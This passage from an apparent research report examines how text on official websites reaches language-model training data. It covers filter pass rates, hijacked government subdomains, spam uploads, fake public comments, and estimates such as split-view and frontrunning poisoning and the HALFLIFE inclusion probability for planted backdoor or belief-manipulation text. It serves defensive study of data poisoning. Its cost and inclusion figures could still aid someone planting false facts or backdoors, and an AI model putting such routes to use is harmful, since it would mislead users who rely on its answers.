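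Quality filters treat legal text differently depending on what their builders count as quality. Parmar and colleagues' classifier rated it among the best material on the web. The FineWeb-Edu filter cut crime and law to 0.7 of its original share, and *CuraWeb* reports that three subjects make up 48.2 per cent of FineWeb-Edu, at the expense of fields such as law and business. In CuraWeb's own dataset, law and government is one of the three largest subjects. The same pages from a justice ministry could therefore gain weight in one dataset and lose it in another.

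Both expectations are probably right, for different pages of the same site. Filters are likely to keep a guide to measles and remove a consultation notice, so the official text that reaches a model is more explanatory than the sites it came from. A site's average pass rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk of belief manipulation, because the pages most likely to pass also state facts in plain sentences.

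Blocking by other publishers could raise the official share of FineWeb-Edu, though it has not visibly done so in the crawl as a whole. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* estimates that over 20 per cent of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that blocked Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. If none of that text was official, removing it would make the official share about a quarter larger, but the study doesn't break down the blocked domains by type of publisher.

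### A matched pass-rate test

A dataset builder can measure the filter's effect by comparing pass rates (the share of text that scores above the threshold) for official pages and other pages on the same topics. The test requires each page's address and text that has been through rule-based filtering and deduplication but not the classifier. Wettig and colleagues released their corpus with topic and format labels and scored it with both the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, so it would be a good starting point.

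The builder first marks the official pages, checking the sites by hand as Nguyen and colleagues did. Hosted outside text, such as the PubMed abstracts, should go in a group of its own. The builder then works out both pass rates within each topic and combines them:

M = Σ wₜaₜ ÷ Σ wₜbₜ

Here wₜ is the share of official text on topic t, aₜ is the pass rate of official text on that topic, and bₜ is the pass rate of other text on it. A value of 1 means official text passes as often as other text on the same topics.

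Suppose official text is half health and half law, and other text is 10 per cent health and 90 per cent law. In health, the filter passes 22 per cent of official text and 20 per cent of other text. In law, it passes 4 per cent of official text and 5 per cent of other text. Overall, 13 per cent of official text passes against 6.5 per cent of other text, so the filter appears to double the weight of official text. But if the other text had the same mix of topics as the official text, 12.5 per cent of it would pass, so M is 13/12.5, or 1.04. The filter in this example favours health text, so a charity's page about measles would benefit almost as much as a health ministry's.

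The unmatched ratio measures how much weight official text gains over other text, whatever the cause, so it is the better number for estimating exposure to poisoning. M shows whether anything besides subject matter contributes to that gain. Matching on format as well would narrow the explanation further, but it could hide a real advantage if official pages pass because they are more often written as articles.

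Using WebOrganizer's format labels could make the comparison circular. WebOrganizer defines a knowledge article partly as one from a moderated platform or a reputable source, and its main labelling model receives the page's address, so it may label a page as a knowledge article partly because the address ends in .gov. Wettig and colleagues also trained a version that uses only the text, which suits this test better despite being slightly less accurate on formats (88.9 per cent against 91.8 per cent).

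The filter's threshold limits how strong a preference the test can show. A FineWeb-Edu threshold of 2 keeps 36 per cent of the text, so no group's pass rate can exceed 2.8 times the average. At a threshold of 3, the maximum is more than 11 times the average. A builder should therefore run the test at the threshold the dataset will use, and count tokens as well as pages. Because pages on one site tend to resemble each other, the builder should estimate the margin of error by resampling whole sites. Otherwise a single large agency could make the result look far more certain than it is.

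If M is well above 1, the builder can delete the institution's name from a sample of official pages and score them again. A clear drop in scores would mean the classifier responds to the name itself. If the scores stay the same, the more likely cause is the way the pages are written.

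## Finding out who can change the text on an official site

Outsiders can easily publish on many official sites, which undermines the assumption behind allowlisting a site by its address. Strangers upload files through open forms or take over addresses that an agency has stopped using. Inventors, companies and members of the public write much of the text in official archives, with the institution's permission. The institution's own leaders can also rewrite any page.

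Someone who can edit an agency's vaccination schedule can replace the real one with a false one, while someone who can only add files to the site leaves the real schedule in place to compete with any false one they upload. An allowlist that admits the whole domain lets in both kinds of change.

### Strangers using open forms

Government sites often let the public upload documents, for example with a complaint or an entry for a community calendar. If the software stores those documents where anyone can open them, a stranger's file gets a web address on the government's domain before any official has read it.

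In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found PDF files advertising hacking services on official American sites. TechRadar's *Criminals publish ads for hacking services on US government websites* lists .gov sites in at least six states and five counties, along with Stanford, Yale and other universities. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab blamed misconfigured services and unpatched faults in the sites' software, and did not think anyone had hacked the sites.

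A similar campaign began in late November 2025. According to SC Media's *AI-generated porn pushed via hijacked State.gov sites*, it reached at least 38 .gov sites in at least 18 states. Granicus, a company whose software supports thousands of government sites, traced the material to files that people had submitted through public forms. Google had indexed the files, so they appeared in search results. Granicus then blocked public access to uploaded documents.

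That explanation doesn't cover every case. Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Websites Are Hosting PDFs Promoting Porn and Scams* notes that some of the affected sites don't use Granicus. Officials in Washington State suspected tools that accept uploads, such as a group calendar on the state's veterans' affairs site. California's Secretary of State suggested that someone had attacked a document portal. In Indiana, a guide to making deepfakes appeared on the health department's site, and the state reported a surge of automated traffic to three of the department's public applications.

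The weakness was well known by then. The Drop Times' *Search-Spam Campaigns Exploit Public Uploads on Trusted Domains* cites a 2016 advisory in which the security team of Drupal, a widely used system for running websites, warned site owners about letting untrusted users upload files to publicly readable storage.

Not all of this spam could have become training text. Some of the affected addresses only redirected visitors elsewhere, so a crawler would have had nothing to store from the official site. The PDFs did contain text, but in each case the agency's own pages were unchanged.

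In February 2025, hackers defaced several pages on the website of the Department of Government Efficiency, a new US federal body, within days of the site's launch. According to Morris (2025), in *Elon Musk’s DOGE launched its website. It was hacked within days*, outsiders could reportedly reach the database that supplied the pages. Such access would let someone change facts on existing pages. But the site was launched hastily and journalists were watching it closely, so it is a poor guide to the security of an established health agency.

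### Counting affected sites from takedown notices

Separate incidents don't show how common the problem is. The largest count comes from *Adult Supervision*, a study in which the security company UpGuard used copyright complaints to find cases.

Spammers put their pages on domains that search engines rate highly, and they often attract clicks with the names of performers from OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for adult content. The performers own their material, so specialist firms search for their names and ask Google to drop unlicensed pages from its results. Google publishes a record of each request, with the copyright owner, the firm that complained and the address of the page.

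UpGuard started with known performers and piracy sites, used their records to find more copyright owners and firms that had filed complaints, and repeated the process. It then picked out the complaints about government and education domains. A university has no reason to advertise leaked pornography, so a complaint about one of its pages suggests that someone has misused the site.

Between September 2011 and 4 May 2026, the complaints named 1,799 such domains in 77 countries, 496 of them government and 1,303 educational. UpGuard published an earlier total in July 2026, which The Drop Times reported as 2,167 domains in 80 countries. The lower figure excludes a burst of 1,477 requests that a single company filed in 2017, many of them specious.

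The number of domains named in requests each year rose from 80 in 2020 to 675 in 2025. UpGuard acknowledges that better detection explains part of the increase. From 2024 to 2025, the number of requests rose about ninefold, from roughly 24,000 to 220,000, while the number of domains nearly doubled. The complaining firms were searching much harder, and many of the extra requests concerned domains that other requests had also named.

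The total could be too high, because a complaint doesn't prove that anyone compromised the site, and Google took no action on about three-quarters of the reported pages. It could also be far too low, because the method catches only spam that uses performers' names. It would miss the 2023 advertisements for hacking services and any false claim about a vaccine. The records also don't show how the spammers got in.

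Gannon (2025), in *Threat Actors Exploit Government Website Vulnerabilities for Phishing Campaigns*, reviewed two years of phishing and found that criminals seemed to abuse .gov domains less often than others. Government domains may be better guarded than most, or the low number of cases may only reflect .gov's small share of the web.

### Neglected and stolen addresses

A large agency may have hundreds of subdomains, which are separate addresses under its main one. Many point to services the agency rents from a cloud-computing company. When a project ends, staff may cancel the service but forget to delete the subdomain's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. An outsider who obtains the abandoned service can then publish under the agency's name.

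In February 2025 hundreds of spam pages appeared on a subdomain of cdc.gov, the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Portal and Burton, researchers at the security company Infoblox, found that the subdomain pointed to a cloud service that the CDC had abandoned. They attribute the takeover to a group they call Hazy Hawk, which had been hijacking the addresses of large organisations since at least December 2023. Its other victims include the Australian health department, the British civil service, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the University of California, Berkeley. In November 2024 the group took over a French government address for the Olympic Games, after the Games had finished and the site had closed.

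A few months later, the US government's vaccine information domain had a similar problem with spam, which began on 10 May 2025 according to Cyber Daily's *Paws and effect* (2025). TechRadar's *US government vaccine hub, other sites abused in cyberattack* describes thousands of AI-written articles, mostly inaccurate or incomplete, on subjects such as video games and restaurants.

Both outlets describe the vaccine site itself as defaced. But Pixel Envy's *A.I. Slop Squatters* quotes 404 Media, which first reported the story, as saying the spam was on a subdomain of vaccines.gov. Laptop Mag's *AI slop ended up on Nvidia and CDC pages* also describes a takeover of abandoned subdomains. The likely cause is a forgotten DNS entry, but this is unconfirmed. If so, the articles appeared alongside the government's vaccine guidance without replacing any of it.

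Neglected subdomains seem to be common. *Danglegeddon* (2026), a study of 12,500 domains by the security company Silent Push, found 16,000 of them and automated the takeover of 4,000. The sample included large companies as well as governments, so the study gives no rate for official sites alone. Taking over a subdomain can also be cheap. Intruder's *Taking over US Treasury subdomains for $3 each* (November 2026) describes how security researchers gained control of five US Treasury addresses and reported the faults, which the owners then fixed.

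Attackers who get into an institution's DNS controls can create new addresses, so they don't need to find a neglected one. CircleID's *Attackers Hijack Government and School DNS Records to Promote Illegal Gambling* covers research from October 2026 in which Infoblox found more than 850 unauthorised entry points under government and educational domains in Bangladesh, India and Mexico. The institutions' main websites were unchanged, so staff checking their own home pages would have noticed nothing. Some of the entry points still worked when Infoblox published its findings.

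The registries that run whole address endings are vulnerable too. *Google Domains Impacted by Recent ccTLD Hijacks* (Arghire, October 2026) reported that attackers had hijacked .gh, .sl and .as, the endings for Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, and used them to obtain security certificates for several Google domains. The reported victim was Google, but Ghana's government publishes under .gov.gh, so whoever controls .gh could in principle redirect government addresses as well. An allowlist pattern such as ".gov." would still match the redirected addresses.

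A public body that publishes under an ordinary ending such as .org can also lose its whole domain to a new owner if the registration expires. This risk matters most for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses.

### Spam and poisoning

These reports show that outsiders can publish under official addresses, sometimes for a few dollars, and have done so on many sites. The spammers wanted search rankings and the money that visitors bring, and none of the reports describes an attempt to poison training data.

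HSToday's *Hacked Government, College Sites Push Malware Via Fake Hacking Tools* names nih.gov and cancer.gov among the sites that hosted fake guides to hacking social media accounts. The people who posted these guides chose official domains because search engines favour them. If dataset builders favour the same domains, people will have a second reason to misuse them, and the ways to get text onto the sites will be the same. Both classifiers in the Nemotron-CC comparison rated many nih.gov pages highly.

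Spam has to attract attention to make money, which makes it easy to find. According to TechRadar, a technologist discovered the vaccine-site spam while searching for cat cafés in Portland. A search like that would not reveal that someone had changed one dose in a vaccination schedule. The known incidents are therefore mostly conspicuous ones, and their number is weak evidence of how often anyone makes quiet changes.

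A crawler may also have stored something other than the spam that was reported. Portal and Burton found that Hazy Hawk screened visitors before sending them to scams, and built its first pages from the content of legitimate sites. One was a straight copy of a New York Times page, probably meant to fool automated checks. A crawler that reached that address might have saved an accurate newspaper page under someone else's domain name.

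### Outside authors with a legitimate place

Outsiders can get text onto an official site without exploiting a security flaw. If they file a patent application, a company report or a public comment, the institution may publish it at a government address without endorsing it.

Patents, which inventors and their lawyers write, are the largest example and make up nearly half of the official text in the Common Pile's training mix. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new and meets the other legal tests, but they do not normally repeat the experiments. The US patent office also publishes most applications 18 months after filing, whether or not it later grants a patent. An applicant can therefore put a doubtful claim about a drug into an official archive, though fees and paperwork make it expensive to do this many times.

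Fabricated company filings have already reached an official site through the normal filing process. In May 2015, someone used the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public filing system to announce a bid for the cosmetics company Avon in the name of an investment firm that did not exist. Avon's share price jumped before the company said it had received no offer.

Court records and parliamentary papers mix text by official and outside authors in a single document. A judge writes a court opinion, but it usually sets out what each side alleged. The congressional hearings in GovInfo include statements from witnesses, who may be company executives or campaigners. A reader can tell an allegation from a finding by the words around it, but a dataset builder who cuts long documents into pieces may separate the allegation from those words.

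Public comments are the easiest way in, since anyone can submit them for free. Regulations.gov, where US agencies publish proposed rules, also hosts the public's responses. The Common Pile's Regulations.gov text consists of documents published by federal agencies, so it does not include public comments as a category. Some of their content can still get through, because an agency issuing a final rule generally has to answer significant comments and often summarises them, but the agency chooses what to repeat and adds its reply. An allowlist that admits everything under .gov would let in the comment pages themselves along with the rules.

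In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million, and the New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million of the fake comments. One college student, who supported the rules, submitted another 7.7 million under invented names. Both were trying to sway a regulator. Many of the comments reused the same wording, which makes duplicates easier to remove, but a language model could now write each one differently.

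The law often requires an agency to accept public comments, so the agency cannot simply close the form, as it could with a calendar that spammers abuse. A dataset builder needs to know whether the archive labels its documents by author. Regulations.gov keeps agency documents separate from comments, so a builder can collect either without the other. Most web pages with a comment box don't separate the two.

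### Revisions by the institution itself

On 19 November 2025 the CDC reversed its published position on vaccines and autism. The old page, which Good Morning America quotes, stated that studies had found "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". The CDC's new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, states that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" and that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

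*Anti-vaccine propaganda added to US CDC website* (Collins, 2025) reports that no new evidence accompanied the change. The Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the *New York Times* that he had personally ordered it, and POZ, a magazine about HIV, reports that nobody consulted the CDC's own developmental disability group. Scientists interviewed for Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* called the new text anti-science and potentially harmful.

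On the revised page, the CDC argues mainly that studies have not ruled out a link to autism for every infant vaccine. No set of studies can exclude every possible effect, so this is no reason to think a link exists. The CDC acknowledges on the same page that major reviews found no association between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and that they rated the strength of that evidence as high, but it then disputes the studies behind those reviews.

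The layout also makes the page harder to use as training text. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", is still there, now with an asterisk. A footnote at the end of the page explains that the heading was kept because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. The heading conveys the opposite message from the paragraph beneath it, and a program that cut the page into sections could separate the asterisk from its explanation.

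The CDC changed the page again in July 2026. Senator Bill Cassidy then agreed to support the nominee to lead the agency, although the page still described the claim as not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*). The page therefore had at least three versions within about eight months, all at an address that any list of trustworthy health sites would probably include.

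Both spammers and the government have changed the text on vaccines.gov. Starting in May 2025, spammers added thousands of articles about cafés and fighter jets. NOTUS's *CDC Quietly Turned Off Its Vaccine Search Tool* established from archived copies that on 24 June, about six weeks later, the government removed the sentence "Vaccines can help you stay healthy" and a section of answers to common questions. The spammers added far more text than the government removed, but only the government's edit is known to have changed the site's advice on vaccines.

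Checking the address can't catch a revision like this, because the domain belongs to the government both before and after the edit. Stronger checks of the same type also fail, because they establish who published the text, which nobody disputes in this case. A valid security certificate would confirm that the page came from the CDC's server, and a telephone call to the agency would confirm that the wording was intended.

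To catch the change, a builder would have to compare the new claim with earlier versions or with other medical sources, and decide which to believe. Always keeping the older text would also mean rejecting real corrections, such as a warning about a newly discovered side effect. Following the majority of health bodies would have worked here, but the builder would then no longer be treating any one agency's web address as enough reason to trust a claim.

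The CDC's revision was authorised and made openly, so it does not count as data poisoning, but such a change can still affect a model's answers. An institution can rewrite many pages consistently and keep the new text online for years, whereas an agency that finds a stranger's file will usually delete it. People are more likely to notice lawful changes than covert ones, however. Journalists and scientists objected to the CDC's new wording within days, and crawlers can collect their articles too.

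## Estimating whether a changed page reaches the training data

A false dose on an agency's vaccination page can affect a model only if a copy of the page enters the training data. That depends on when someone copies the page, how much of it the extraction software keeps, and whether it passes the filters. Carlini and colleagues (2023, final version 2024) focused on timing and described two attacks that exploit the gap between when someone checks a page and when someone copies it.

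### Addresses that change hands

The maintainers of some image datasets publish only a list of web addresses, because the files are too large or legally too risky to distribute. They may have checked an image months or years before a user downloads it. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this delay "split-view poisoning", because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

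The cheapest version of the attack uses expired domain names, because whoever buys one controls every listed address on that domain. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71 per cent of the images were on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have taken control of 0.01 per cent of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for 60 dollars.

Older lists were more vulnerable. In PubFig, a 2010 list of celebrity photographs, 6.48 per cent of the images were on expired domains. But even on the day COYO-700M was released in 2022, 0.1 per cent of its images were on expired domains that could be bought for less than 1,000 dollars in total. Some owners had let their domains lapse during the nearly one year it took to compile the list.

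To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset and answered every request with an error message. It logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team also looked for signs of a real attack, meaning domains where both the owner and the images had changed. It found none in LAION-400M and only one in another dataset, a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements.

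Split-view poisoning doesn't work on stored text. Common Crawl saves the page itself, and datasets such as C4 and FineWeb contain the text, so everyone who downloads them gets the same words. If a public body's domain lapses in 2027 and someone else buys it, a dataset built from 2025 copies doesn't change. The new owner's text could enter a dataset only through a later crawl, where it would go through the same filters as any other page. The 60-dollar figure therefore doesn't indicate the cost of poisoning a text dataset.

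An allowlist can still admit a hijacker's text if its domains are checked and crawled at different times. Nguyen and colleagues checked who ran the domains on their government list, but they took the text from three existing datasets, FineFineWeb, Nemotron-CC and MagaCorpus, whose pages crawlers had saved at other times. If someone hijacked a subdomain in the month of the crawl and the agency recovered it before the check, the domain would pass and the hijacker's text would enter the training data. The team's manual review would probably catch an article about cat cafés, but not a changed dose. A builder who checks the list before crawling the sites could likewise miss a hijacking that happens in between.

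Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the image file. If any part of the file changes, so does the code. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. When a user turns the check on, the program discards any image that no longer matches its hash.

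Many images fail the hash check for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional for this reason, and three datasets published after the warning had none. Hash checks would probably work even less well for official web pages, since a new menu or "last updated" date changes the file.

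### Edits that last only as long as a snapshot

The second attack, frontrunning poisoning, requires control of a page for only a short time. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in the copy. But the software copied articles in a regular order, so an outsider could estimate when it would reach a given article.

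Carlini and colleagues tested this without editing anything, by comparing past snapshots with 18 months of edit history. In most cases they could predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. About 32 per cent of reversions took more than an hour. From the accuracy of the predictions and the speed of reversions, they estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of the articles in an English snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. Smaller editions tended to be easier targets because their copying times were more predictable.

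The 6.5 per cent estimate does not account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive users, and the team acknowledged that real rates would be lower. But the estimate also assumes that the attacker makes only one attempt per article. As defences, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

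Timing matters for official sites too, though they don't have thousands of volunteers watching for bad edits. If a crawler visits a page once every T days, at an unpredictable moment, and a change stays up for d days, the chance that the crawler saves the changed version is roughly d/T. With monthly visits, a defacement that lasts one day has about a 3 per cent chance of being saved, and a change that nobody notices for a month is almost certain to be saved.

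Common Crawl returns less often to pages that rarely change. If it visits an old guidance page once a year, a change that lasts a month has only an 8 per cent chance of being captured. But if the crawler does save the changed version, the archive may not hold a corrected copy for another year.

### The HALFLIFE estimate for public comments

The inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues published in July 2026 covers the steps after the crawl. They call the method HALFLIFE, and for comment sections its three factors are:

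- **The page accepts outside text: 0.034.** The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and detected comment sections on 3.4 per cent of them.
- **Extraction keeps the text: 0.719.** On saved copies of those pages, the team replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the extraction software used for Olmo 3. The planted text survived 71.9 per cent of the time.
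- **The filters pass the page: 0.055.** Rule-based filters passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of what was left.

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent.) Earlier research had found 250 planted documents sufficient for a backdoor, so Graf and colleagues asked how many pages an attacker would have to try to get that many into the dataset. At 0.13 per cent, the attacker would have to try 250 ÷ 0.0013, or about 190,000 pages, which is roughly one in 11,000 of the pages in a monthly crawl.

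The figure of 190,000 counts pages chosen at random, and only about one in 29 of those has a comment section. An attacker would presumably skip the rest. Among pages with one, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 per cent, so an attacker would need to post around 6,300 comments for 250 documents to survive.

But a page with a comment section may not accept a stranger's comment. An appendix to the paper lists 372,883 pages with comment sections, of which 84,429 (23 per cent) accept posts without an account. That total is far larger than the main sample could produce, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so only the proportion is useful. Counting just the pages that don't require an account would reduce the overall estimate from 0.13 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. Spam filters and moderators would lower it further. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites,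 for ethical reasons, and acknowledge that they could not see defences that run on a site's server.

The team sampled pages that Common Crawl had already saved, and treated the planted comments as if they had been there at the time. A real comment would have to stay up until the crawler returned, which the estimate also doesn't account for.

The planted text itself made little difference to the filters, which passed one comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for pages with planted ones, but Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. They also had a language model reword comments over several rounds, using feedback on which versions had passed, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate.

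This makes sense if the filters evaluate whole documents. A 40-word comment is a small part of most pages, so whether it passes the filters depends mainly on the article above it. The same should hold for a small change to an agency's own text. If the filters would keep the original vaccination page, they will almost certainly keep the version with one wrong number.

### Advertisements, scripts and rewriting

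Some ways of putting text on someone else's page don't get it into the training data. Graf and colleagues applied HALFLIFE to advertisements that anyone can buy and that outside networks place automatically on websites. Of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, 92.9 per cent were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. The advertisement loads only when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run them.

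Some crawlers do run scripts, so the team revisited 10,000 of the pages with software that behaves like a browser. Most advertising slots then filled, but 75.9 per cent of the advertisements were inside frames that keep their content separate from the page's text. Another 5.6 per cent had text in the page itself, but none of it came from an advertiser. About two-thirds of that text was topic suggestions that Google shows when a slot goes unsold, and the rest was stray computer code.

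Official sites load some of their content with scripts. If a health agency's dashboard uses a script to fetch case numbers when a visitor opens the page, Common Crawl will save the page without the numbers. An intruder who changed the numbers would mislead the agency's visitors but would not affect a dataset built from that crawl.

Synthetic rewriting of the kind used for Nemotron-CC is another obstacle. Graf and colleagues planted text in pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of the documents. The trigger for one backdoor attack survived in only 6.7 per cent, and the random characters that another backdoor attack relied on survived in 1.2 per cent.

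Rewriting therefore offers some protection against backdoors but not much against belief manipulation. It would lower the estimate for comments from 0.13 to about 0.09 per cent. Nobody seems to have tested whether rewriting preserves a small factual error of the kind an intruder might introduce on an official page. A model can easily drop a brand preference in a stray comment when it rewrites a paragraph, but a faithful paraphrase should keep a dose in a vaccination schedule, so a wrong dose could well survive more than 65 per cent of the time.

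### Anti-AI tools as a real-world test

HALFLIFE is a simulation, but some website owners have since provided something closer to a field test. They object to AI companies collecting their pages, so they deliberately feed junk to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the output of three tools that produce this junk. The Poison Fountain service generates plausible text and computer code containing errors. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages to waste its time.

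The team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and audited 322 of them by hand. It found errors in 68 per cent, such as made-up facts and code that could not work as described. It then reproduced the published filtering pipelines of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM and ran the tools' text through them, along with ordinary pages for comparison. The table gives the share of documents that passed each pipeline.

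| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain (text only) | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| The English pages among those | 33.2% | 46.8% | not given |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 pipelines more often than the average Common Crawl page, mainly because it is in English and most of the crawl isn't. Compared with English pages alone, it passed FineWeb less often and C4 about as often. Its code passed a fourth pipeline, built for the code dataset used to train StarCoder2, 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95.0 per cent for real code from GitHub.

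Nearly all the removals of Poison Fountain's text came from one rule, which requires most of the words in a document to contain a letter. The pipelines did not remove the text because of its errors. Most of it imitates technical documentation, which is full of symbols and numbers, and real documentation failed the same rule even more often. Of the 158 text documents in the audit, 27 survived FineWeb's filters, and 23 of those contained errors. DCLM's quality classifier, applied on its own, rated 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English pages.

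A page's presentation could greatly affect whether it passes the filters. The team recreated the page format of another tarpit, made by a blogger, and filled it with meaningless generated text. FineWeb's filters passed 91.9 per cent of these pages. When the team removed only the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, the rate fell to 16.4 per cent.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also checked whether crawlers had collected this material. Members of anti-AI communities on Reddit had disclosed eight public addresses that served it, and Common Crawl had saved output from three of them. In the six crawls from January to June 2026, it stored 564 distinct documents, 495 of them from one Nepenthes site. The other five addresses yielded nothing usable. One, for example, blocked AI crawlers, and another generated its text in the visitor's browser, so the saved pages were empty.

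Only the Nepenthes site was old enough for its pages to appear in the released version of FineWeb, which stops at June 2025. Common Crawl had saved 36 of the site's pages in two of the 2025 crawls that FineWeb draws on. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the 36. That page's time stamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second. One sentence on the page describes the Red Sox playing against the Dutch, and FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5 per cent confidence.

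This result allows a rare comparison between a simulated survival rate and a real dataset. The reproduced pipeline had passed 3.0 per cent of the archived Nepenthes pages. At that rate, about one page in 36 would survive, and the team found one. This is weak confirmation, because one success in 36 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 15 per cent. Still, it shows that deliberately generated nonsense has passed every step and entered a dataset that people use. The developer of Nepenthes wanted to waste crawlers' time, not to spread a claim, and apparently made no effort to get past filters.

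### The calculation for an official page

The HALFLIFE figures don't apply directly to official sites, but the same kind of multiplication works. For example, someone might change one dose in an English-language vaccination guide on a national health agency's website, and the change might stay up for several months before the agency notices.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The change is on the page | 1 | Assumed, because the question is what happens next |
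| The dataset uses a copy with the change | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Extraction keeps the changed text | 0.95 | Assumed; the measured figure for comments is 0.719 |
| The filters pass the page | 0.33 | Measured by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues for English pages of all kinds under FineWeb's filters |
| **The changed text is in the dataset** | **0.16** | Product of the four |

Setting the first factor to 1 assumes that the attacker can change the page, which is the hardest part of the attack. The takedown notices and other incident reports show how many official domains outsiders have misused, but not how likely a particular person is to be able to alter a particular page. The overall risk is 0.16 multiplied by that probability, which may be very small for a well-run agency's main pages.

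The second factor's value of 0.5 is little more than a guess. A crawler has to visit the page during those months, and the builder's deduplication has to keep the changed copy rather than an earlier or corrected one. Access is probably not the main obstacle. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) rated 89 of 100 government sites as simple or easy for software to fetch. However, Zyte sells web-scraping services, and Common Crawl may rarely visit a site even if it is easy to fetch.

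Common Crawl also cuts off very large files. According to Common Crawl, the limit was 1 MiB (about a million characters of plain English text) until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since then. A short guide would fit within either limit, but a change near the end of a very long report might never be saved. Some developers also use pages from other sources. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of 245 billion raw pages taken partly from other providers, and outsiders can't know when those providers visited a given site.

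Extraction software is designed to find a page's main text, so it should preserve the guide more reliably than it preserves comments. The assumed figure of 0.95 is based on that reasoning, but Graf and colleagues measured only comments. The figure should be lower if the dose is in a table and the software drops the table or scrambles its columns.

The fourth factor has the best evidence but varies widely. The measured rate for C4's filters is 0.47, which would raise the final result to 0.22. For Olmo 3's filters, leaving the language step out of Graf and colleagues' figures gives 0.288 × 0.471, or 0.14, and a result of about 0.06, assuming that English pages pass the remaining steps at the same rate as other pages. If the page were full of figures and FineWeb's filters treated it like technical documentation, the rate would be 0.003 and the result about 0.001, no higher than for a comment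 on a random page.

A rate measured on one pipeline is a poor guide to the rate on another, and future pipelines may differ more. The Beam team sorted its pages by subject before filtering and used separate filters for each group, partly to keep technical material that the usual rules would discard. Under such a scheme, a page of statistics might be as likely to survive filtering as a page of prose.

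The result of 0.16 is nearly 120 times the 0.0013 for comments. A factor of 29 comes from assuming that the attacker already has access, and most of the rest comes from assuming that the page is in English. Hardly any of the difference comes from the page being official, so a change to a charity's vaccination guide would have about the same chance of reaching the training data.

Official status would matter if the quality classifier favoured the agency's style of writing, or if the builder used an allowlist. An allowlist that admitted official pages straight from the crawl, with no other filter, would raise the fourth factor to 1 and triple the result to 0.48. MixtureVitae's allowlist could not bypass filtering in this way, because Nguyen and colleagues searched datasets that other teams had already filtered.

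Even a page that is likely to be included adds only one document to a dataset, or a few if the builder keeps copies from several crawls or repeats good pages. Someone who posts 6,300 comments can expect to add about 250 documents, though each comment has a much smaller chance of inclusion. A hijacked subdomain has some of both advantages because it can hold thousands of pages under an official address. But each page has to pass the filters on its own text, and Common Crawl limits how many pages it takes from any one domain.

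### No published rate for official domains

There seems to be no published measurement of how many pages from official domains enter training data. The existing figures show that crawlers reach these sites, but not how many of the pages survive filtering. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, reports that Common Crawl had collected 13,556 pages from the UK government's data portal, data.gov.uk, by April 2024. Lantern, an anti-censorship developer, summarises a search that found 325 of 326 Chinese government and state-media domains in Common Crawl's archive.

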